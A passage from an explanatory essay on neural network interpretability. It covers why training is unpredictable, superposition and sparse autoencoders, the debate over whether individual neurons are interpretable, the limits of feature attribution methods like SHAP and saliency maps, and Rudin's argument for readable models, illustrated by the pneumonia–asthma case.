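The first is sensitivity to the starting point. In a simple population model, each new value is 4*x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the previous value. After ten steps, starting at 0.51 gives 0.530, while starting at 0.52 gives 0.996. For networks, Stein and Raidl focus mainly on the distribution from which developers draw the initial weights. They cite an experiment in which a network failed to converge with one distribution but converged with another that differed in a single parameter. They acknowledge that it is debatable whether this is a small change.

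The second reason is feedback between the weights during training, since each weight's update depends on the current values of the others, which are also changing. Suppose a model multiplies its input by *w*₁ and then by *w*₂, and the desired output for an input of 1 is 1. The loss is (*w*₁*w*₂ − 1)², and its slope with respect to *w*₁ is 2(*w*₁*w*₂ − 1)*w*₂. If *w*₁ starts at 2 and *w*₂ at 0.1, the slopes are −0.16 and −3.2, so the first update moves *w*₂ 20 times as far as *w*₁. With a step size of 0.05, the weights end near 2.05 and 0.49. If they start at 0.1 and 2 instead, they end near 0.49 and 2.05.

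A person can work out on paper how two weights evolve. For realistic networks, researchers lack a manageable theory of how the weights evolve, so they run experiments and generalise from the results. Stein and Raidl note that this approach brings the usual problems of statistical inference, and that some findings about networks have failed to replicate.

The third reason is that the learned parameters depend on the training data, including their order. In one experiment that Stein and Raidl describe, a shape-recognition network's accuracy on new images depended on how long it was trained on simple shapes before harder ones. In another, a change to one training image, too subtle for people to notice by looking at it, flipped the predictions for 16 of 30 test images. The researchers had searched for a harmful change, so most invisible changes are probably much less damaging.

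Stein and Raidl suspect that some of this opacity is irreducible, because removing its sources would fundamentally change how networks learn. This is clearly true of the content of the data, since a network that did not respond to its examples could not learn from them. It is less obvious for the order of the data, since ID5R learns the same decision tree from the same examples in any order. The argument is also strongest for the exact path the weights take during training. Ecologists can describe how predator and prey populations rise and fall without following each animal, and Stein and Raidl suggest looking for similarly coarse descriptions of training.

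### Equal scores, different behaviour

The unpredictability of training matters to engineers because the resulting networks often behave differently from one another, as D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. In the story about the tanks, a network that recognised tanks would have scored as highly as one that recognised sunshine.

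D'Amour and colleagues show that this can happen even in a model with two parameters. In a standard model of epidemics, β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and *D* is how long that person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, cases grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, so the early data determine only this difference. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 per day and *D* = 10 days and when β = 0.7 per day and *D* = 2 days. At the peak, about 30% of the population is infected in the first case and about 5% in the second.

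The epidemic model is transparent. Both parameters have a known meaning, so an epidemiologist can observe how long patients stay infectious and discard the wrong pair of values. A network may be underspecified in the same way, but its engineers usually don't know which parameters to check or what to check them against.

In their main experiment on images, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test photographs from ImageNet, a standard dataset, the models' average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

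The team also tested 30 copies of a larger model that had first trained on a much bigger collection. These copies made fewer errors than the ResNet-50 copies but were not consistently more alike. Their accuracy on pixelated images was far higher, at 55.5%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But on images with altered contrast, the standard deviation was 1.9 points, compared with 0.8 for ResNet-50. This may be partly because ResNet-50 got only 9% of these images right, which left less room for variation.

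D'Amour and colleagues found similar differences when they trained ten versions of a medical system that looks for eye disease in photographs of the retina. They tested the versions on images from a type of camera missing from the training data, and accuracy varied more between versions on these images than on the standard test set. Two versions gave about equally reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but their reliability differed markedly for the fifth. A hospital choosing between them by their standard test results could not have foreseen this difference.

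### A microprocessor with nothing hidden

If complete access were enough, standard methods of analysis should at least work on a device that engineers already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this by applying methods that neuroscientists use on brains to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers. They had a map of its 3,510 transistors and a simulation that gave the state of every transistor and wire. They treated the start-up of three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

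"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that disabled each transistor of a simulated chip in turn and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while 1,565 others made no difference. Another 186 stopped only one game. The transistors form general-purpose parts such as adders, which a game may or may not need while it starts, so it would be a mistake to call those that stopped only Donkey Kong "Donkey Kong transistors".

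Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. Several showed a strong relationship, but the researchers knew from the chip's design that none of the five they examined was directly related to brightness. Other methods partly succeeded. One detected the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Another correctly showed that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, where results collect, but not that the accumulator also affects the registers.

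None of the methods recovered the organisation that engineering students learn. The chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and uses an arithmetic unit to carry it out. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. More recordings of the same kind would not have helped much, since Jonas and Kording already had all the data they could want.

It may still be possible to work out how an unfamiliar chip operates, despite the results of this experiment. Jonas and Kording blame the methods rather than the task. They say they would have learned more from lesions if they had controlled exactly which code the chip was running, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip had them. The researchers who explained how a network does modular addition had both advantages, because they knew what the network computed and could give it any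 pair of numbers.

The comparison between chips and networks is limited, because a small team designed the 6502 from separate modules, whereas training does not require a network's functions to be separate. This suggests that networks are harder to analyse. False findings about networks are also harder to detect, because Jonas and Kording could check their results against the chip's known design, but most networks have no such design.

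The chip's meaningful parts are its adders and registers, and an engineer can point to the transistors that make up each one. A network can store more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap, which researchers call superposition. Its meaningful parts therefore need not be individual neurons or fixed groups of neurons.

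## What the smallest meaningful part of a network is

To find faults in a network as they would in the carousel program, engineers would need parts like the variable `slot`, which they can name once and trust to mean the same thing for every later input. The neuron is the obvious candidate. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, opens with a 2022 description of an ideal image classifier, in which each neuron responds to a single visual feature, such as the colour red or a dog's snout.

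### Neurons with several meanings

Real networks did not seem to work this way. InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, has a neuron that responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers found many more such neurons, which they call polysemantic. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, January 2026) still described them as widespread in language models.

Polysemantic neurons respond to several unrelated features, which makes the weights around them ambiguous. If two connected neurons each respond to five unrelated features, the single weight between them governs 25 connections between features, as *what are polysemantic neurons* points out. An engineer who lowers that weight because the network confuses cats with dogs may also change how it recognises cars.

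### How three features fit into two numbers

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. Suppose a layer holds only two numbers, but the network has to keep track of three features, A, B and C. It can give each feature its own direction in a plane, 120° from the other two:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.866), C = (−0.5, −0.866)

When only A is present, the layer holds (1, 0). To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the two numbers by that feature's coordinates and adds the results. This gives 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. A function that replaces negative numbers with zero then removes the two false readings.

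The method fails when features occur together. If A and B are both present, the layer holds their sum, (0.5, 0.866), and the readout for each is 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, the sum is (0, 0), the same as when none is present.

Superposition is useful only when features are rare. If three features each occur independently in half of all inputs, two or more of them coincide half the time. If each occurs in 1% of inputs, two or more coincide in only about one input in 3,400. Most real features are rare. For example, few sentences mention Colorado, and few photographs contain a dog's snout.

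In this example, the first of the two numbers changes whenever any of the three features appears. Someone who recorded only that number would call it polysemantic, although every feature has a definite direction.

Larger layers can hold many more nearly perpendicular directions. In a layer with 512 numbers, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.04, compared with 0.5 in the plane. Ten other active features would shift a reading by about 0.14, which a threshold can remove. Five hundred would shift it by about 1, as much as the feature itself.

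In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether training produces such arrangements. They trained tiny networks to compress five features into two numbers and then restore them. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Ordinary training can therefore produce superposition, but the researchers deliberately made the features rare, and the experiment could not show how heavily larger networks use it.

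### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions and not neurons, someone has to find the directions. The most popular tool for this has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a list of activations *x* as a longer list *f* in which most entries are zero. Its encoder computes *f*, and its decoder uses *f* to build an approximation of *x*, written *x̂*:

*f* = max(0, *W*ₑ(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

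*x̂* = *W*_d *f* + *b*

*W*ₑ and *W*_d are tables of weights, and *b* and *c* are lists of constants. Each column of *W*_d is one item in a dictionary of directions, and the matching entry in *f* is the strength of that item. Training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*f*‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the approximation. The second is the sum of the active items' strengths, multiplied by λ. The developer picks λ to set how strongly training favours short descriptions.

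With the three directions above, both *f* = (1, 0, 0) and *f* = (2, 1, 1) reproduce the point (1, 0) exactly, because equal amounts of A, B and C cancel out. The second term is four times as large for (2, 1, 1), so training favours (1, 0, 0), which uses only A.

The dictionary items start without labels. To label one, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly, and a person or a language model proposes a description. They can test the description by asking another model to use it to predict how strongly new text will activate the item. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic turned a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 items, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. An evaluator who did not know which were which found the items much easier to interpret than the neurons.

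### What went wrong with the dictionaries

A dictionary only approximates the network, and the missing part can matter a great deal. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much a language model's predictions worsen when its activations at one layer are replaced with the output of one of the best autoencoders of the time. They usually became about as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, replied that this seemed true but that such conversions into computing power are hard to get right.

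The items also depend on the size of the dictionary. In Anthropic's 2023 work, a small dictionary had one item for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, and a larger dictionary had three. Sometimes a specific item replaces a general one on certain inputs. An item for words that begin with S may not activate on "short" because "short" has its own item. The S item's label is then wrong, but nobody would notice the error from its strongest examples.

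In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared how well autoencoders and linear probes detect harmful intent in users' messages. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations that researchers train on labelled examples. The probes were almost perfect, even on kinds of messages missing from their training data. No single dictionary item could fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 items did well on messages similar to those examples but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, and the team gave autoencoders a lower priority afterwards. However, researchers have to specify what a probe should detect, whereas an autoencoder can find features that nobody had thought of.

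Researchers disagree about how useful autoencoders are for other purposes. The benchmark AxBench found that simple methods were better than autoencoders at steering a model, which means changing its activations to change its behaviour. A later paper argued the opposite. Anthropic was still developing new kinds of autoencoder in June 2026 (*Circuits Updates*, 2026).

Readable labels can also be misleading. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. They had tested so many locations that some matched by chance. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks that have random parameters and have learned nothing. A convincing set of labels is therefore weak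 evidence unless the same method gives much worse results on an untrained network.

The decoder also assumes that features add together and that a longer step in one direction means more of the same thing. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) constructed a counterexample for common language models. Adding one direction at four different strengths steered a model towards four different tasks. In another experiment, two directions that each steered the model towards one task steered it towards an unrelated third task when added together. Hewitt deliberately searched for these directions, so they may be unusual, but they show that a direction doesn't always represent a single concept.

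### The return to neurons

Researchers had built dictionaries because they thought neurons were too tangled to study directly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested that belief in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, using Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight language model with about 459,000 neurons. They gave it sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars" and compared its scores for "have" and "has". Using 300 pairs of sentences, they ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on the difference between the two scores. They then left the top-ranked neurons unchanged and fixed all the others at their average activations.

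Their measure of faithfulness is

(*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(nothing))

where *m* is the average difference between the scores of the right and wrong verbs, and "nothing" means that every neuron is fixed at its average. If the difference is 4 for the whole model, 3.6 for the circuit and 0 for nothing, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on new sentences. Circuits made of autoencoder features were no smaller.

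Part of the earlier advantage of autoencoders over neurons arose because many comparisons used the output of a neuron layer, which already mixes the contributions of all its neurons. Arora and colleagues used the activations of the neurons themselves and got circuits about 100 times smaller. One reason to expect this is that the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a role that an arbitrary direction lacks.

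A neuron in a small circuit may still have more than one meaning. One that helps to choose between "have" and "has" could do something unrelated when the text is about chemistry. But the team also found single neurons with recognisable functions. For most of 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", changing one neuron's activation made the model name the state instead of its capital.

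In October 2026, Nick Cammarata made a much broader claim. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers, himself included, misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who now works at the startup Goodfire, had helped to describe the polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, he now thinks that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape found in both.

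Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer design features but the same size and data. Almost none of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret in the original, but 99–100% were in the new version. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, neurons covered broader categories, such as cars in general, and he did not see them combining unrelated things.

Neurons in language models can have strong negative activations as well as positive ones, so Cammarata examined what he calls neuron "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, he estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, while 2–4% are not yet understood. Many apparent mixtures of jobs grew by association during training. One neuron first responded to "iy", then to "diy" and finally to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".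 Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations an analyst considers.

Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it stands to gain if networks are easy to read. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying or partnering with the company, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. These commercial interests make tests by other groups more valuable.

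In November, Goodfire published more detailed measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of the model's many groups of neurons. Turning off the weakest 92.2% of activations in these groups raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either one role or one that mattered far more than the rest, but some were polysemantic.

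The team also had AI agents describe each neuron and tested whether the descriptions predicted its activations. A model that read only the description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is lenient because random text is seldom about the neuron's subject. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

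Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, studied neurons by their effect on a model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* describes a neuron that makes the word "John" more likely both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about the Gospels, one of which is John's. The neuron looks polysemantic, or responsive to unrelated concepts, if judged only by its inputs, but its effect on the output is the same in both cases. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) uses neurons to audit models and to check whether methods for making a model forget hazardous knowledge really remove it.

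### Objections and possible tests

*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton's team at ARC could not fully explain a network with 432 parameters. Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

Goodfire's sparsity figure also came from a single model. The group inneratom-ai (2026) therefore measured 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token (a word or part of one) fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the router sorts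 text, but the group has not yet checked this in the model Goodfire used.

A neuron can have a clear meaning even if 286,000 of them are needed at once, so these numbers are consistent with Cammarata. But they mean that a complete account of a single output gets longer as models grow. Bushnaq's warning also applies to the 2.9%, since a small rise in loss can correspond to a large drop in ability.

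testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that the results depend on which texts Goodfire tested. Engineers most need explanations when a model meets something strange, so the post suggests trying nonsense text, messages designed to defeat safety training and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself.

The disagreement is partly about words. Almost any group of inputs has something in common, and someone who already knows that a neuron responds to cats and cars can look for a shape that fits both. The two views are easier to tell apart when they make different predictions.

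| Test | If neurons mix unrelated features | If most neurons have one job |
|---|---|---|
| Show the cat-and-car neuron V shapes without cats or cars | Little response | Strong response |
| Train again from other random parameters | Unrelated features share neurons in new combinations | Similar groupings appear again |
| Train a smaller network | More unrelated features in each neuron | Broader categories |
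| Predict activations on unusual text from the descriptions | Many failures | Predictions mostly hold |

Cammarata's smaller versions of InceptionV1 support the second view on the third test, at least for one design. The last test matters most to engineers. inneratom-ai plans to check the 90% figure with its own labelling study.

Perhaps neither single neurons nor autoencoder features are always the right unit. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) found that features for the days of the week share a core group of neurons, while additional neurons distinguish the days. The best unit for "Tuesday" would then be a combination of neurons, even if each neuron in it had a clear role.

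### Why labels are not enough

Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* (2026) lists 8.6 million neurons from nine models, with 1.3 million explanations from its users. Even if every neuron had one clear job, an engineer would still need to know how the neurons affect one another. Superposition may make those interactions hard to understand even if the neurons themselves are free of it.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes this middle position. Neurons in a transformer pass information to one another largely through the residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. About 459,000 neurons share a stream of 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B. Linsefors argues that the stream therefore needs compression far more than the neurons do, and that superposition in both places would create too much noise.

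With the three directions in a plane, if one neuron adds A to the stream and a later neuron reads B, the connection between them has a strength of −0.5, even if A has no bearing on B. Turner, Wu and Batson study connections like this, which are useless or harmful to the model, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026). Such a connection can be strong even between two features that never occur together, so an engineer who followed the strongest connections could end up explaining something the model never does. Turner and colleagues note that this problem would remain even with a perfect list of features.

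*The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions whether such a list could completely describe a network, since some of the computation may not consist of features that people can name. Even for the carousel program, someone who knew the names `slot` and `steps` but not the operations could not tell whether the program adds the two numbers or multiplies them.

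## Explaining outputs by inputs, and building readable models instead

An engineer who does not know what a network's neurons represent can still try to find out which parts of an input led to an output. If the network rejects a loan applicant, the cause might be a low income or a missed payment. Feature attribution methods score every input by how much it mattered. Here "feature" means an input, such as income or a pixel's brightness, and not something the model represents internally. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, mention uses of these methods in clinical trials, cancer diagnosis and intensive care alerts.

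### Scores from gradients

The simplest score is a gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. Training uses the same kind of calculation to find how the loss depends on each parameter. An image classifier has one gradient per pixel, and a saliency map shows these gradients as a picture.

A gradient can miss an input that clearly mattered. Suppose a model's score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as income rises to 50,000 a year, and then stays at 1. For an applicant who earns 80,000, the gradient is zero, because earning slightly more or less would change nothing. Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input *b* to the actual input *x*:

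score of input *i* = (*xᵢ* − *bᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*(*b* + α(*x* − *b*)) dα

With a baseline of zero income, the gradient is 1/50,000 for the first five-eighths of the path and zero for the rest. The average is 1/80,000, and multiplying it by 80,000 gives income a score of 1.

Other variants are meant to produce clearer pictures. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero as it passes them back through the network. GradCAM uses the gradient at a late layer to highlight whole regions of an image.

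### Scores from removing inputs

LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, runs the model on many altered copies of an input, such as a photograph with different patches covered in each copy. It then fits a weighted sum that approximates the model's outputs on these copies, and uses the weights as scores for the parts of the input. The weighted sum only has to be accurate near the original input, so it can be much simpler than the model.

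Shapley values come from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's winnings among its members according to what each contributes. SHAP, a popular method from 2017, treats the inputs as the team and the model's output as the winnings. The score of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum runs over every group *S* of the other inputs, *n* is the number of inputs and |*S*| is the size of the group. The value *v*(*S*) is the output when only the inputs in *S* keep their actual values and the rest take baseline values. The second bracket is therefore the change in output when input *i* joins the group. The factorials give the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*, so the score is the average contribution over all orders. Twenty inputs have more than a million subsets,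 so software usually estimates the average from a sample.

Suppose a bank records whether each applicant has a steady job and whether they have paid their bills on time, using 1 for yes and 0 for no. One model grants a loan only if both are true (AND), and another grants it if at least one is true (OR). Both models grant a loan to an applicant with the input (1, 1). The baseline is (0, 0).

With AND, adding the job first changes the output by AND(1, 0) − AND(0, 0) = 0. Adding it second changes the output by AND(1, 1) − AND(0, 1) = 1, so the average is 0.5. With OR, the changes are 1 and 0, which also average 0.5. The payment record also scores 0.5 in both models.

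An applicant who lost the job would lose the loan under AND but keep it under OR, and an engineer cannot tell from the scores which would happen. Integrated gradients have the same limitation. If we write AND as *x*₁*x*₂ and OR as *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₁*x*₂, the gradients along the path are α for AND and 1 − α for OR, and both average 0.5. Running the model once more, on the input (0, 1), distinguishes the two, because the output is 0 under AND and 1 under OR.

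### Saliency maps of random networks

A saliency map may look convincing but depend little on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the parameters of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. The parameters contain everything a network has learned, so a map must change when they do to be useful for debugging.

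Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed when the network's layers were randomised, but maps from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same, even when every layer was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines objects without any training. Someone who saw the outline of a bird could easily have concluded that the network had recognised the bird.

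With integrated gradients, whether each pixel counted for or against the label soon had nothing to do with its sign in the original map, but the bird remained visible. The formula multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. If the baseline is black, every black pixel scores zero, so the shape of the picture is visible regardless of what the network has learned.

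In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks had learned no real connection between images and labels, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as a person might expect from a network that had learned to recognise digits.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of such tests depends on the task. It used pictures that each contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained networks to identify only one of them. Guided backpropagation passed as well as plain gradients did, since it highlighted the object that determined the label. The 2018 tests therefore do not prove that guided backpropagation is always useless, but an engineer rarely knows in advance whether it will work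 on a new task.

Researchers still use the randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to HiT, an image classifier designed to produce its own saliency maps, and found that the maps changed greatly when the parameters were randomised. Passing the test is a minimum requirement, because a map that depends on the parameters can still mislead people about what the network would do with a different picture.

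### Searching for an unknown cue

People want explanations partly to catch networks that rely on something irrelevant, such as the weather in the story about tanks. Ribeiro's team trained a classifier on photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. Of 27 students, 10 trusted the classifier before they saw LIME's explanations and only 3 did afterwards. However, snow is a large and familiar part of a picture, and 12 of the students had already suspected that the classifier relied on it.

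In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran a harder trial with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They counted a model as defective if adding the cue to other images made it predict that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if the figure was below 10%.

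The maps usually highlighted the tag when a defective model received an image containing it, but they often did so for sound models too. The team measured how closely each map resembled an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For dog photographs, gradient maps scored 0.71 with the defective model and 0.76 with the sound one. All the attribution methods had trouble with the blurred background.

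The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Some participants saw only its predictions. Others also saw SmoothGrad maps, the training examples that most influenced a prediction, or scores from TCAV, which measures how much an output depends on a user-defined concept. The table gives the median answers on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

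| What participants saw | Defective model, no warning about cues | Defective model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations made people less enthusiastic about the defective model but did not lead them to reject it. The training examples lowered the rating of the sound model just as much. Only people who had a warning and saw TCAV scores rejected the defective model, and TCAV requires someone to name the concept first. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a different measure for comparing explanations and concluded that some kinds of explanation may be able to reveal unknown cues.

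### Different models with the same scores

The problem with AND and OR comes from the scores themselves, so better pictures would not solve it. Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general result about methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. In a complete method, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over the baseline. In a linear method, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single inputs, each input's score depends only on that input's function.

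Suppose two models take income as their only input. Both output 0.6 for an income of 40,000, and both average 0.5 over the baseline. Completeness then requires a score of 0.1 for income in both models. But close to 40,000, one model's output may rise with income while the other's falls, so an applicant can't learn from the score whether a higher income would help.

The theorem extends this to any number of inputs. It applies if the models are flexible enough to change their behaviour far from an input without changing it nearby, as most neural networks are. If someone uses only the scores to tell two kinds of local behaviour apart, such as "rises with income" and "falls with income", the chances of recognising each kind correctly add up to at most 1 in the worst case. This is no better than a coin toss, which gives 0.5 for each.

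A worst case might never occur in practice, so the team also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the change in output. In almost all the experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients predicted the results little better than random guessing. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

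*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a more pessimistic theorem, that scores for single inputs fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs. It proposes scoring groups of inputs together. In the AND example, the job and the payment record would share one score, so there would be no need to divide an effect that neither has alone.

The scores remain useful for narrower purposes. They recover a linear model exactly, and a gradient correctly describes the effect of a small enough change. An engineer who already suspects that a model relies on a hospital tag can look at the maps for images that contain it. Such maps also give false alarms, so the engineer should then remove the tag and run the model again.

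Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct experiment. If a model's output cannot change too abruptly, enough random trials will almost certainly reveal whether the output depends on an input. By their formula, if changing one input by up to 5% can move the output by 1%, five runs have a 92% chance of detecting the effect. Testing ten pixels that may matter only in combination requires about 20,000 runs.

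Removing part of an input also causes problems, because the network may never have been trained on an image with a black square or a sentence with a missing word. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that the output then reflects how the model handles unfamiliar inputs rather than what the missing part contributed. Their remedy is to hide parts of the input throughout training so that the model learns to handle missing parts.

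### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that an explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong. If it matched the model in every case, people could use the explanation and discard the model. An explanation that is right 90% of the time leaves a judge or doctor unsure whether to trust it in a particular case.

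Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, express the usual view that simple models capture only relatively simple relations, while networks solve harder problems but are harder to understand. Rudin's best-known counterexample is COMPAS, a commercial score with a secret formula that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. On data from Florida, three short rules about age, sex and previous offences were about as accurate as COMPAS. One of them predicts an arrest within two years for anyone with more than three previous offences.

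Rudin expects such cases to be common because many different models often fit the same data equally well, and a large set of good models probably includes a simple one. This is plausible for tables of meaningful quantities, but a particular task may have no simple model that does well, and finding one can take a great deal of computation. D'Amour and colleagues saw a danger in having many good models, since models with equally good test scores can behave differently.

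### Asthma in the pneumonia model

In the 1990s, Rich Caruana worked on a project to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. A neural network was the most accurate model. But another team had used the same data to train a system that produced readable rules, and one rule gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death.

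The rule described the data correctly. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where prompt treatment made them less likely to die than other patients. Sending them home because a model rated them low-risk would have taken away the treatment that kept their risk low. The researchers decided not to use the neural network, since it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody knew about.

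Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in 2015 with an additive model. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, give the general formula for this type:

*F*(*x*) = *f*₀ + Σ *fᵢ*(*xᵢ*) + Σ *fᵢⱼ*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*)

Each *fᵢ* is a curve that shows how one input, such as age, raises or lowers the predicted risk. Each *fᵢⱼ* covers a pair of inputs, which people can view as a coloured grid. The curves can have any shape, but no part of the model combines more than two inputs. A doctor can also tell AND from OR by looking up the prediction for each combination.

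The new model had a separate, negative term for asthma. If that term were −0.3 in log-odds, the scale such models use for probabilities, it would multiply the odds of death by e^−0.3, or 0.74, and reduce a 10% risk to about 7.6%. A doctor who sees this can set the term to zero or make it positive without changing the rest of the model. The model also assigned a lower risk to patients with a history of chest pain, which suggests that the problem was not limited to asthma.

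Deleting asthma from the data before training would have been less safe, because inputs correlated with asthma could have picked up its misleading effect, and nobody would have known where to look for it. Leaving asthma in the data keeps most of that effect in one place.

The case supports Rudin but does not show that readable models prevent mistakes. Someone had to know how hospitals treat asthma to recognise the term as dangerous. A SHAP score for the neural network might also have alerted a doctor to the pattern, but the network would have had no single term to correct. When two inputs almost always occur together, an additive model can assign their joint effect to either one, so its curves may look more certain than they are.

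### Accuracy on tables of data

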